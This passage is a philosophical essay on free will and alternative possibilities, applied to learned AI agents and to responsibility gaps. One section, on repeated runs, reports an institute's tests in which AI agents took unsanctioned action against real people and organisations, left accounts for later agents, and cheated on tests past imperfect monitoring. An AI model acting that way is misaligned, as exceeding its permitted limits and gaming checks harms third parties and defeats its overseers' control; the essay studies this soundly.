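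List objects that the Consequence Argument confuses two levels by asking whether agents have a choice about physical facts. Cyr and Gilley reply that such questions make sense. People can have a choice about whether there is beer in the fridge, and someone who presses the right button at a particle collider may have a choice about whether it contains an electron. List also rejects the idea that options are merely whatever an observer cannot rule out. He thinks it is simpler to take psychology and decision theory literally when they describe people as having several options.

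List has a point, because both futures are compatible with all the facts about Clara's mind. Even a psychologist who knew everything at the agential level couldn't tell which drink she would have. But the critics are right that the physical facts leave only one future, and List's model doesn't show that we should ignore those facts when we ask what Clara can do.

Sekatskaya and Gebharter try to repair List's view by stating explicitly what it holds fixed. Under their principle of Supervenient Fixity, we hold fixed the laws and everything in the agential past, but not the physical details that gave rise to it. The state p2 then counts as a relevant possibility, so Clara could have had coffee. She would have had it if the physical past had been slightly different. This makes the view a form of traditional compatibilism, although List presented it as libertarianism. It is stricter than most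 other forms, which also allow Clara's desires to differ. Cyr and Gilley would still want a reason for letting the physical past vary. The importance of psychology in explaining behaviour provides some reason, but it may not satisfy anyone who thinks we have no control over the past.

Alfred Mele further objects that whether an undecided Clara has tea or coffee depends on whether the world is in p1 or p2, which she doesn't control. Her choice therefore looks like luck, as Paul's did when he went out to join Nina. List replies that only some of the actions possible for a person are rational given her beliefs and preferences. *Two Intuitions about Free Will* (List and Rabinowicz 2011) discusses the idea that free will requires both the possibility of acting otherwise and a choice that the agent intentionally endorses. In an example from Sekatskaya and Gebharter, a neuroscientist might interfere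 with Clara's brain so that her hand picks up a glass of vodka. That is also a possible future, but it wouldn't be a free act, because vodka played no part in her deliberation. If she has tea or coffee, she has it for her own reasons.

This explains why both tea and coffee would be rational choices, but not how Clara controls which one she has. Sekatskaya and Gebharter accept that nothing about her at the agential level settles her choice in advance, and point out that this follows from any view on which people can choose differently in exactly the same state of mind. List's view therefore has the same problem with luck as ordinary libertarianism, even though it is compatible with determinism.

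### Maier's simple compatibilism

In *Options and Agency*, Maier, like List, thinks that an agent's options are not just what physics leaves open. But he treats options as basic instead of distinguishing levels, and he calls his view "simple compatibilism". According to Kikkert and Vetter, Maier grants that having options one doesn't take seems incompatible with determinism, but he thinks that incompatibilists need to argue that it is.

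Maier believes that the Consequence Argument fails because it needs a principle he calls Inheritance. Roughly, Inheritance is the claim that if determinism is true and Clara has the option of coffee but doesn't take it, she is also able to make the past or the laws of nature different. Neither of Maier's two principles about options implies Inheritance. He also thinks that our actions aren't fine-grained enough to give us that sort of control, just as a dart player doesn't have the option of hitting a particular point on the board.

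The comparison with darts shows that Clara could have the option of coffee without having the option of making a particular change in the past. But an incompatibilist needs only the less specific claim that she could do something that would require a different past or different laws. Being able to hit the top half of a dartboard does seem to imply being able to hit the board. Maier could reply that options relate agents to types of act, and that "making the past different" isn't a type of act. The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show that Clara had the option of coffee. Kikkert and Vetter add that there may be true principles about options besides Maier's two, since he rejects some candidates but doesn't prove that there are no others.

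Maier's principle that options must be possible also leaves open which facts we should hold fixed when judging what is possible. If "possible" meant possible given the laws and the whole past, nobody in a deterministic world would have an option they didn't take. Maier must therefore have a weaker kind of possibility in mind.

In an earlier paper (2015), Maier criticised semicompatibilism, the view that determinism is compatible with responsibility even if it rules out alternatives. He explained general abilities, skills and other powers in terms of options, and inferred that semicompatibilists cannot easily say that determinism takes away people's options but leaves them the powers that make it fair to blame them.

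Cyr replies in *Is Semicompatibilism Unstable?* that "option" is ambiguous between a contrastive reading and a non-contrastive, or unary, one. He argues that Maier's criticism assumes the contrastive reading, which semicompatibilists reject. On the unary reading, Clara had the option of tea even if determinism ruled out coffee.

Cyr then argues that unary options can explain the other powers just as well. On Maier's definition, Rachel has the general ability to speak Mandarin if she has the option of speaking it in a suitable proportion of similar circumstances. This definition doesn't mention alternatives, so a semicompatibilist can accept it. Maier's definition of potential is harder to keep. It says that Rachel has the potential to learn Mandarin if there is a series of actions, each an option for her, that would give her the ability. Suppose she never takes a class and determinism rules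 out alternatives. Then taking a class was never an option for her, so by this definition she lacked even the potential to learn. Cyr can avoid this result by requiring only that such a series could have been open to her, as some of his wording suggests. With that change, his reply shows that semicompatibilists can give a unified account of these powers.

### Was Luther unable to recant, or unwilling?

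Compatibilists disagree about whether Luther's refusal to recant is a case of freedom without alternatives. On the reading that List attributes to Kane, who drew on Daniel Dennett's *Elbow Room* (1984), Luther's supposed words "I can do no other" took full responsibility for an act that followed from who he was, and didn't deny that he had free will. If we also take his words literally, he acted freely even though he was unable to recant, so free will doesn't require an alternative. Alvarez, however, understands the words to mean that he found recanting unacceptable.

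List thinks Luther could have recanted, but not "without sacrificing his integrity". On this reading, Luther was unwilling rather than unable to recant. List adds that endorsing what one does, as Luther clearly did, isn't enough for free will, even if free will requires it. He says freedom that never included an ability to do otherwise would be "watered-down".

Luther knew how to recant and had the opportunity, but he may have been unable to form the intention to do so, rather than merely unwilling. Alan may likewise know how to lift a spider and have one in front of him, but be too afraid to form the intention to lift it. If Luther's conscience made it impossible for him to intend to recant, he was like Alan in that respect. But Alan's fear wouldn't go away if he learned that the spider was harmless, whereas Luther reportedly said he would recant if Scripture or plain reason convinced him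 that he was wrong. A unary theorist can use this difference to explain why Luther was responsible, without deciding whether he could have recanted that day.

On List's account, Luther could have recanted only if his agential state was compatible with his doing so. If everything in his mind led to his refusal, he couldn't have recanted, even though only his values prevented it. List could say that free will requires only that people can do otherwise on some occasions, so Luther could have had free will without having an alternative on this one. But this reply would concede most of what Dennett needs for his reading of the case.

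### What each camp holds fixed

Clara's drink shows how these views differ. The table gives each view's answer to whether she could have had coffee in a deterministic world.

| View | What its defenders hold fixed | Could she have had coffee? |
|---|---|---|
| Incompatibilism | The laws and the whole past | No |
| Multiple-pasts compatibilism | The laws, but not the whole past | Yes, with a different past |
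| Local-miracle compatibilism | Most of the past, but not every law | Yes, with slightly different laws |
| Schlosser's conditional account | Her repertoire, but not her reasons or intentions | Yes, if she would have responded to a reason for having it |
| List's view, as Sekatskaya and Gebharter repair it | The laws and her agential past | Yes, if she was undecided |
| Maier's simple compatibilism | No particular set of facts, because options are basic | Yes, if it was an option for her |
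| Semicompatibilism | Its defenders can leave this open | Perhaps not, but she may still be responsible for having tea |

Part of the disagreement is about which facts to hold fixed. An incompatibilist and someone who accepts the repaired version of List's view can agree that p1 leads to tea, that p2 leads to coffee and that Clara's state of mind is the same in both. They can also agree that she couldn't have had coffee given p1, but could have had it given only her state of mind. They disagree about which of these two claims matters to whether she was free.

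Ordinary speech doesn't settle this, because what we hold fixed depends on why we are asking. When we are choosing a team, we say that the tennis player without a racquet can serve, but we don't say so when we need someone to serve right now. Incompatibilists reply that what we hold fixed is more definite when we ask about our own lives. As Sekatskaya and Gebharter describe the incompatibilist view, a philosopher who wonders whether she could have become a physicist is asking about herself, with the past she actually had. A compatibilist who follows List can agree, but take that past to consist of what she knew, wanted and did, rather than the position of every particle in her brain.

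## Does a learned agent have alternatives?

Engineers can often save a copy of an artificial system and run it again from the same point, whereas nobody can return Clara to the exact state she was in just before noon. This gives the dispute over which facts to hold fixed a practical side. A learned agent is an artificial system that learned how to choose actions through training, not from hand-written rules. Its policy is the function that maps its situation to an action, or to a probability for each action.

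### One policy, two settings

Suppose a wheeled robot carries medicines around a hospital. It made thousands of practice trips, and a training program adjusted the numbers inside it so that actions leading to quick, safe deliveries got higher scores. At one junction, its policy gives the lift a score of 2, the ramp a score of 1 and the stairs a score of −3.

The robot's software turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives about 7.39, 2.72 and 0.05, and dividing each result by their total, about 10.16. The robot can then either sample an action with these probabilities or always take the action with the highest score.

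| Action | Score | Probability when sampling | Probability when taking the top action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 2 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Ramp | 1 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Stairs | −3 | 0.005 | 0 |

Suppose the robot takes the lift. On a unary account of ability, it can take the lift in either setting, and whether it could have taken the ramp is a separate question. A contrastive theorist needs to know whether it could also have taken the ramp, and the answer depends on what she holds fixed. Alvarez would ask about the robot's skill and opportunity, Steward about its exact internal state, and List about its aims and beliefs. In the last column below, somebody has locked the gate to the ramp and the robot hasn't detected this.

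| Question | Sampling | Top action | Top action, gate locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it take the lift? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it have the skill and opportunity to take the ramp? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Could it take the ramp, given its exact internal state? | Only if nothing fixed the draw | No | No |
| Could it choose the ramp, given only its aims and beliefs? | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps, but it would not get through |

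Guidance control doesn't depend on whether the ramp is open, because the locked gate plays no part in how the robot came to take the lift. To test for guidance control, we would leave the gate locked, put a long queue at the lift, and see whether the ramp's score rises above the lift's.

Engineers can also block an action inside the software. If a filter deletes the ramp before the robot selects anything, the sampling probabilities become about 0.993 for the lift and 0.007 for the stairs. A robot that takes its top action goes to the lift, as it would have without the filter. It is then much like Jones, who could not even have decided otherwise, although the filter operates every time, while Black only waits. If the filter instead lets the robot select the ramp and then substitutes the lift, the robot is more like Martin, who could have decided to spare his friend.

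Whether a block removes every alternative depends on what we include in our model of the situation. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, who use causal models to study agency, give the example of Mr Jones, who can turn his garden sprinkler on or leave it off. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that includes only the sprinkler and the grass, but he may still be able to walk around his garden. Similarly, when the gate is locked, the robot has no alternative in a model that includes only the lift and the ramp, but it has one if the model also includes waiting in the corridor.

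### Sampling is not yet choosing

Ordinary sampling doesn't give the robot the open alternatives an incompatibilist wants, even though it lets the robot take actions other than the top one. When the robot samples, its computer generates a number between 0 and 1. The robot takes the lift if the number is below 0.73, the stairs if it is very close to 1, and the ramp otherwise. Most programs calculate such numbers deterministically from a starting value called a seed, so with the same seed and the same situation, the robot does the same thing again.

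A device that measures physical noise could give the robot a number that nothing had determined in advance. The robot would then be like the radium atom, which might or might not emit a particle but doesn't choose to. Clech (2026), in *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability*, requires both that prior causes leave an agent's act open and that the agent be the source of the act, since an undetermined event may be mere noise.

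A measure called plasticity helps show what random selection lacks. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, by Hadi, reports a talk in which David Abel of Google DeepMind defined plasticity as how much an agent's observations influence its later actions. In one small experiment, an agent repeatedly chose between two options with uncertain payoffs. Its plasticity fell as it chose at random more often, and reached zero when all its choices were random. An agent that repeats one action whatever it observes also has zero plasticity.

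The hospital robot differs from both of these agents because a queue at the lift changes its scores and therefore its probabilities. But once the probabilities are fixed, nothing the robot observes or aims at influences the draw. The scores explain why it might take the ramp and why it would probably take the lift, but not why it took the ramp rather than the lift on this occasion. The same kind of explanation is missing for Paul's decision to join Nina on the balcony.

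Randomness can still be useful to an agent. A security robot might learn to vary its patrol because burglars could exploit a regular route. Its mixture of routes is then a response to that risk, although the particular route it takes tonight is not. The patrol looks like the work of an agent because of how the robot arrived at the mixture.

Sampling also produces possibilities that we would hesitate to call options. The hospital robot heads for the stairs at about one junction in 200, even though training has pushed the stairs' score far below the others. If the robot fell down the stairs, an engineer would call this a failure and probably change the settings.

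### Taking the top action does not settle the matter

The opposite mistake is to infer that the robot has no alternatives because it always takes its top action. List (2025) argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that an agent can be predictable and still choose. He dislikes alcoholic drinks, so his friends can predict that he won't order one in a restaurant, but he still has a choice.

List applies his notion of agential possibility to computers too, so the robot may be in the same position as Clara when she was undecided. Described at the agential level, the robot aims to deliver quickly and represents both routes as clear. That description might fit both an internal state in which the lift scores highest and another, produced by a slightly different camera image, in which the ramp does.

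This works only if the scores are not part of the agential description. If the scores are the robot's preferences, and it always acts on the strongest one, its agential state settles what it will do. List could say, as he does about his own choice of drinks, that a preference explains a choice without removing the other option. But a person who prefers juice can presumably order wine on a whim, while the robot's rule prevents it from acting against its strongest preference. For a system this simple, it is hard to say which inner states belong to its point of view and which are only machinery.

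Sekatskaya and Gebharter's collapse argument is also stronger when applied to software. An engineer could restore the robot's saved state a thousand times and watch it take the lift each time, so Cyr and Gilley's comparison with a video game is almost literally true of the robot. List would reply, as in Clara's case, that the reruns hold fixed details that his notion of possibility leaves out.

A simpler reason not to let the setting decide whether the robot has alternatives is that an engineer can change it without retraining the robot. The engineer can switch from sampling to always taking the top action, or move gradually from one to the other by lowering the temperature, a number that divides all the scores. At a temperature of 0.1, the scores become 20, 10 and −30, and the robot takes the ramp about once in 22,000 times. This doesn't change what the robot has learned, what it can detect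 or how its scores respond to a queue. If having alternatives is part of being an agent, it should depend on facts like these. An incompatibilist can agree, and conclude that a deterministic robot lacks alternatives in both settings.

### List's checklist and Martela's claim

List proposes that an AI system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- Intentional agency: it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
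- Alternative possibilities: it has different courses of action to choose from.
- Causal control: those beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does.

To decide whether a system meets them, List asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to think it does. He adapts this method from Daniel Dennett, who sometimes treated a system as an agent by definition if we can usefully predict it by attributing beliefs and desires to it. List treats the success of such explanations only as evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself.

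List's case for alternatives depends on how such explanations work. When we explain why people voted for a party, we assume that they could choose among several, compared them in light of their aims, and picked one on that basis. We ask the same kind of question about machines, such as why a self-driving car drove through a junction rather than stopping. He concludes that if we explain a system's behaviour this way, we must assume that it has options.

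Locke's man is a problem for this inference, because his pleasure in the company explains why he stays even though he can't leave. List can say that the man at least had a choice between deciding to stay and deciding to leave. The robot whose filter deletes the ramp has no such choice, but the lift's higher score still seems to explain why the robot took it. So an explanation may require only that the agent evaluated several actions, not that more than one was open to it, and a unary theorist can accept this.

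Sampling gives the robot's preferences less causal control over its actions, even though it seems to offer the robot more alternatives. On List's account, a mental state makes the difference to an action if the agent would not have acted that way without it, and would still have acted that way with it in similar circumstances. A robot that takes its top action can meet both requirements. When it samples, it takes the ramp or the stairs in more than a quarter of the cases in which it favours the lift, so it often fails the second requirement.

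List attributes free will to a system only where an explanation in terms of choice is clearly better than one without it. A chess program evaluates the legal moves and plays the best one, but we can also describe it as a function from each position to the next, without mentioning choice. A thermostat is even simpler. List grants that the chess case is disputable, because the function may have to refer to the program's objective, which would reintroduce choice. The hospital robot is probably too simple to qualify, but a system that can pursue a long task in unfamiliar surroundings might.

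List doesn't claim that any current system meets his criteria. But Frank Martela, a Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher, argued in 2025 that agents built on large language models already meet all three conditions, according to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*. He examined Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and "Spitenik", a fictional killer drone with the capacities of today's unmanned aircraft. According to The Debrief, his reason is that we have to assume such agents have free will if we want to understand and predict them.

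Martela calls this "functional free will" and distinguishes it from physical free will. List rejects the distinction because it suggests that the functional kind is inferior, whereas he thinks free will exists only at the level of agents. Martela's evidence is thin because one of his two agents doesn't exist, so nobody can test whether a simpler explanation would predict its behaviour as well. He thinks his approach applies broadly to other language-model systems, but each system would need separate evidence that explaining its behaviour requires functional free will.

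Critics can also question whether language models have the beliefs and desires that the first condition requires. A model may give different users inconsistent answers, which suggests that it has no stable view. List cites a reply by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that training a model to predict text could lead it to form beliefs, because accurate beliefs would help it predict, though they regard this as largely an empirical question. List also cites experiments by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that language models had learned consistent internal representations of places and dates. Such representations may work like beliefs, but they don't show that a model has aims of its own.

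Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, questions whether large language models are agents at all. She suggests calling something an agent only if things can be "up to" it, which is close to how Alvarez and Steward describe the power to act. Her standard is harder to meet than List's if his requires only a successful explanation in terms of choice. But List would say that such an explanation is our best evidence that something is up to a system, and van Lier's phrase doesn't provide a different test.

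Clech accepts that List's notion is useful but wants a stronger one. An agent has what he calls substantive agency only if the complete set of prior causes leaves more than one continuation open and the act itself first settles which one happens. A deterministic program fails this condition, and so would every human being in a deterministic world. The condition is therefore an objection to compatibilism in general and gives no reason to treat machines differently from equally determined people.

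### Success rates and empowerment

Engineers often judge an agent by its success rate. If the hospital robot completes 95 of 100 deliveries, we know how reliably it does one thing, but not what else it could have done. A success rate is therefore a unary measure, like the one Jaster uses to define ability.

Empowerment is a contrastive measure. It is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about what the agent will observe later:

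Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; O)

Here A is the action, O is the later observation, and I(A; O) is their mutual information, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action, so the formula uses the action probabilities p(a) that maximize it.

- If every action leads to the same outcome, the outcome carries no information about the action, and empowerment is 0 bits.
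- If two actions lead without error to two different outcomes, empowerment is 1 bit.
- If each of those actions fails 10% of the time and produces the other outcome, the uncertainty that remains is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or about 0.47 bits. Empowerment is then about 0.53 bits.

An agent can therefore have a perfect success rate and no empowerment. Locke's man, locked in a room, succeeds every time he tries to stay there, but his empowerment is 0 bits if staying and leaving are the only outcomes we distinguish.

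Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, calculate empowerment one step ahead for a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze. There is cheese at one end of the crossbar and an electric shock at the other, and both arrangements are equally likely. The agent can go left, go right or go down to a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once it has gone left or right, it is trapped there and gets the same cheese or shock again whatever it does.

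| Where the agent is | What it expects its next action to produce | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Cheese or shock with equal probability if it goes left or right; an arrow if it visits the cue | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
| In a trap | The same observation, whatever it does | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |
| At the cue | Cheese on one side, shock on the other, the same arrow if it stays | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits |

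The agent has three actions at the start but only 1 bit on this measure, because it expects the same mixture of cheese and shock on both sides. Reading the cue lets it expect different outcomes from the two sides, though the cheese stays where it was and the agent has no new actions. Horty's gambler would benefit in a similar way if she learned which side of the coin was up. On this measure, an agent can gain alternatives just by learning what its actions will do.

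The measure can therefore differ depending on whether we calculate it from the agent's beliefs about what its actions will do or from the facts. Wilson and colleagues call the first subjective empowerment and the second objective empowerment. Locke's man believes he can leave, so his subjective empowerment is 1 bit, but his objective empowerment is zero. In the maze, the researchers gave the agent accurate beliefs about the probabilities, so the two are equal.

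They also distinguish potential from actual empowerment. Potential empowerment, which the table gives, assumes that the agent is free to select any action. Actual empowerment takes the agent's preferences into account. In an example borrowed from Daniel Polani, a footballer with the ball can send it in many directions, but in front of an open goal her wish to score leaves only one. Similarly, an agent that prefers cheese will always visit the cue and then go to the cheese, so its actual empowerment is 0 bits throughout. The distinction parallels the disagreement about Luther, who had many options if we ignore his conscience and perhaps only one if we hold it fixed.

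Neither version of empowerment measures whether a policy chooses. If the hospital robot's three actions lead to three different outcomes, its potential empowerment is about 1.585 bits whether or not it samples. If we instead use the robot's own action probabilities, the figure is about 0.88 bits when it samples and zero when it takes its most probable action. The 0.88 bits come from the random draw, the part of the process that the robot's aims don't guide.

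Empowerment also depends on which outcomes we distinguish. Wilson and colleagues built their own maze because a standard software version has 24 possible observations, and empowerment there is already at its maximum at the start. The measure also doesn't reflect whether the outcomes are worth having. Baumann's prisoner, who can bang his head against either wall, has 1 bit of empowerment, the same as someone choosing between two careers.

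The researchers treat higher empowerment as a sign of greater agency, and suggest that as it rises, people will have to govern AI systems by influencing their preferences rather than by imposing external constraints. One small maze is weak support for that. Its traps are external constraints that reduce any agent's empowerment to 0 bits, however much the agent knew beforehand. The researchers also set the agent's beliefs by hand, so the example illustrates the measure but provides little evidence about what training produces.

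### What repeated runs can show

Another way to look for alternatives is to give a system the same task many times. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent took unsanctioned action directed at real people or organisations in 10 of the runs. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, so the figures don't describe ordinary use.

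Mythos 5 was able to take such action, at least in Mele's simple sense, since it did. The runs also show that it could finish an attempt at the exercise without doing so. This is good evidence of two general abilities, or at least of two things the model can do across a range of circumstances. It doesn't show that, in any of the nine runs, the model could have held back at the moment it acted.

One reason is that the runs differed. Some used a new version of the exercise and others an existing one. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the permitted limits. AISI also found that one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents discovered and used, so the runs were not independent. An agent that stayed within its limits may have done so because it never met the circumstances that led another agent to exceed them.

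Even identical runs would leave the question open, because if the agents sampled, the random draws alone could have made them act differently. A better experiment would save the agent's state just before an unsanctioned action and continue from there many times with new draws. If the agent held back in half the continuations, we would know that its state and situation had allowed both courses of action. We still wouldn't know whether it held back for a reason or only because the draws were different.

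Researchers could test this by changing the agent's reasons. AISI says it had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people or exploiting their internet access. If adding that instruction at the saved point made an agent stop, its behaviour would be sensitive to the instruction, which is evidence of the kind of control Fischer describes. MacDermott and colleagues propose a similar test for agency in general. They ask whether a system would adapt its behaviour if its actions had different consequences. Mr Jones, for example, would presumably stop watering grass that didn't need it. This test also works on a system that always takes its top action and so does the same thing in every identical run.

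Good behaviour over a series of runs is weak evidence that a model can't do otherwise. A model that took unsanctioned action in 3% of runs would have about a one in three chance of getting through 35 independent runs without doing so. Observers may also miss some cases. In a separate study of cheating in its tests, AISI described its figures as lower bounds because its monitoring could overlook some attempts.

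A model that does something more often doesn't necessarily have more alternatives. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. This is a difference in what the models tend to do. A model that attacked in 90% of runs and one that attacked in 10% would each have shown that it can both attack and refrain, but we couldn't infer from the rates whether either could have done otherwise in a particular run.

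## Who is responsible for what a learned agent does?

Suppose the hospital robot takes the ramp with a full load, tips over and spills the medicines, and a patient misses a dose. The robot is causally responsible for the spill, just as a patch of ice could have been. *Beyond Personhood* (Dai 2024) distinguishes this from moral responsibility, which matters when we want to hold someone to account. The candidates for moral responsibility include the company that made the robot, the hospital that operates it, the porter who oversees its trips on a screen and, less plausibly, the robot itself.

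Dai examines AI systems using three conditions that List and Philip Pettit set for holding an agent responsible. The agent must face a morally significant choice, be able to judge the options, and have enough control to choose between them. Dai thinks the last condition is a problem for many kinds of harm, since a system may represent one action as better without being able to take it.

That condition is contrastive, whereas a unary theorist would ask only whether the agent controlled what it did. The robot might pass this test, because its scores respond to queues and obstacles, but it probably has no grasp of why a missed dose matters. Fischer and Ravizza also require an agent to see itself as someone whom others may fairly blame, and the robot doesn't. So neither account makes this robot a suitable target for blame, and the remaining candidates are the people around it.

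### Which control do the makers lack?

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that learning machines can cause harm for which we cannot justly hold anyone responsible. With ordinary machines, he thinks, the instructions determine who is responsible. If a user burns down their house while using a candle in the normal way, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The user learns from the instructions, written or unwritten, how the device will behave, and so control passes from the maker to the user.

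Nobody can write such instructions for behaviour that a machine has yet to learn. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, so the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented the wait. *Learning robots and human responsibility* (Marino and Tamburrini, 2006) likewise connects questions of responsibility and liability to the limits on predicting and explaining what learning robots do.

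Matthias takes his notion of control from Fischer and Ravizza, whose guidance control does not require an alternative. But he says control includes the ability to select from a set of "available alternative actions", which makes his notion contrastive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* also explains the gap partly in terms of intervention, saying that the less people can directly control a technology or intervene in what it does, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it.

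The manufacturer seems to lack both kinds of control over that half hour. It had no way to step in, and the wait resulted from the lift's process rather than the manufacturer's deliberation. But the manufacturer had both kinds of control over designing and selling the lift, since it did so for its own reasons and could have done something else.

Matthias allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling such a lift without warning buyers of the dangers. He adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell, and he doesn't think society can realistically give up learning machines. Whether there was a safe alternative depends on the contrast set. Perhaps the manufacturer couldn't have sold a learning lift that never made such mistakes, but it could have sold an older kind with fixed rules and longer average waits. A unary theorist would ask how the manufacturer reached its decision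 and whether it would have responded to evidence of serious risk.

Matthias himself stresses that a machine learning by trial and error is bound to make errors. A manufacturer who knows this can foresee that some passengers will have very long waits, even if it cannot foresee which ones. So the gap is narrower than he suggests. It may be unfair to blame the manufacturer for this executive's wait, but it is fair to blame it for selling a machine that would sometimes strand people, if the risk was unreasonable.

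In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) sorts philosophers into those who accept that there is a responsibility gap, those who think they can close it and those who deny it exists. He imagines a car factory that runs by itself once someone presses a button. One day a part is missing, and the machines redesign the car to do without it. Calderonio thinks it may be too much to hold the person who pressed the button fully responsible for the altered car, which that person could neither foresee nor control. But he denies that the machines decided anything, because they cannot object when someone starts them, whereas a living organism can choose whether to respond to a stimulus.

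This test for agency is contrastive, but it requires an alternative at the wrong point. A woman woken by her alarm had no choice about waking, yet what she does once she is up can be her own action. Likewise, whether the machines acted depends on how they came to redesign the car, or on what else they could have done when they found the part missing.

### How much difference could the agent have made?

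Computer scientists and philosophers have also written definitions of responsibility that a program could apply. An early example is the degree of blameworthiness that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) define in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. It compares the act a with each alternative a′ that the agent could have performed:

δ = max(0, P(harm if a) − P(harm if a′))

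Blame relative to a′ = δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

Here c(a) and c(a′) are the costs of the two acts to the agent. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less the costs count. The agent's degree of blame is the highest value the formula gives for any alternative. The formula includes costs because we don't usually blame Bob for Tom's death if Bob could have saved him only by giving up his own life.

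Suppose the chance of a spill is 0.6 if the robot takes the ramp and 0.1 if it takes the lift. We can treat the robot as a candidate for blame just to illustrate the formula.

- If both routes cost the same, the robot's degree of blame for taking the ramp is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.
- If the lift costs 2 units more and N is 10, the degree of blame is 0.5 × (10 − 2)/10 = 0.4.
- If the ramp is the only possible action, we can compare it only with itself, so the degree of blame is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.

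In the last case the robot does the same thing with the same risk, but the formula assigns it no blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that agents always have choices, so they didn't design the formula for that case. But they make a similar requirement for intention, counting an act as intended only if the agent had at least two possible actions. Their example is an epileptic seizure, which nobody intends. A unary theorist can agree that the seizure isn't intended, because it doesn't come from the person's reasons, and still say that a person with only one possible action may intend that action.

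Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also apply the formula to a Frankfurt case in which Jones poisons Smith. Otherwise, Black would have tried to persuade Jones to shoot Smith. If Black was certain to succeed, Smith was certain to die either way, so Jones's degree of blame for the death is 1 − 1 = 0. If Black had only a 90% chance of success, the degree is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Jones's blame therefore depends on how persuasive Black would have been, although Black did nothing. Frankfurt argued that such a fact is irrelevant because it plays no part in explaining what Jones did.

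The probabilities in the formula needn't be the agent's own. A drunk driver may believe he is unlikely to hit anyone, and a doctor may think a drug is safe because she hasn't read the warnings. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities the doctor should have had. So we have to decide whose information to use before we can calculate how much difference an agent could have made.

### An alternative the agent believes in

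Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, sets three conditions on responsibility for an outcome:

- Control: the agent had control over the act. Beckers assumes that an AI system meets this condition whenever its program is working correctly.
- Causation: the act caused the outcome. Roughly, it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the outcome, and some other act would not have produced it by the same route.
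- Belief: the agent believed that another act would have avoided responsibility. Either the other act would have made the outcome less likely, or it would have left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to be its cause.

Beckers treats the control condition as unary when he applies it to AI, because a program can work correctly when only one action is open to it. He brings in alternatives through the other two conditions, but the alternative needn't be one that would have prevented the outcome. If Jones knows nothing about Black, he believes that Smith will live unless he poisons him, so Jones is responsible for Smith's death even though he could not have prevented it.

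The second half of the belief condition covers people who know that they can't prevent the outcome. In a firing squad of ten, each soldier may be sure that the prisoner will die whether or not he shoots, so no soldier raises the probability of death. On a definition based only on that probability, none is responsible. Beckers finds this unacceptable. On his definition, each soldier is responsible because that soldier could have avoided being a cause of the death.

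A unary theorist would say something close to this about the soldiers, but for a different reason. If a soldier could not have held his fire, he would not be responsible under Beckers's definition, but a unary theorist would still ask whether he fired for his own reasons. Beckers defines responsibility for consequences, which he treats as weaker than blame, so he could add that a responsible soldier may still be excused from blame.

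### A strategy for preventing the outcome

Work on collective decisions often sets a stricter standard. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, hold an agent responsible for an outcome only if the agent at some point had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever anyone else did. They attribute the principle behind this definition to Frankfurt, although he stated it to reject it. The requirement resembles the strongest stit condition, that the agent could have guaranteed the opposite result.

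The main example is a rule for launching nuclear missiles. The President must authorise the launch, and then two officers must turn their keys at the same time. The keys are 12 feet apart, so neither officer can turn both. If the missiles are launched, all three are responsible, since each could have prevented it. But if the country is under attack and the President doesn't authorise a launch, nobody is responsible for the failure to retaliate. The President couldn't have guaranteed a launch, because either officer might have refused to turn a key.

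Naumov and Tao call this a responsibility gap, but it differs from the one Matthias described. It arises because they look for one individual who could have prevented the outcome, and it would exist even if everyone involved were a competent adult who knew exactly what would happen.

They prove that, when everyone knows what has happened so far, a procedure has no such gap if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship". In an elected dictatorship, every way the decision could go includes a point at which a single agent could have secured either outcome. Suppose a dean can decide a question herself or leave it to a committee of three that votes by secret ballot. No member can settle the vote alone, so none is individually responsible for the result. The dean is responsible for whatever the committee decides, because she could have chosen the opposite outcome herself.

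Like the dean, a hospital manager who could have kept the robot off the ramp doesn't lose responsibility by letting the robot choose the route. But this depends on her knowing what her options would achieve. Naumov and Tao don't blame someone who draws the short straw without knowing which one it is. By the same reasoning, a manager who can't tell which of two routes is dangerous isn't to blame for choosing the dangerous one, though she still knows that leaving the robot in its cupboard would prevent it from spilling anything.

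### One spill and four tests

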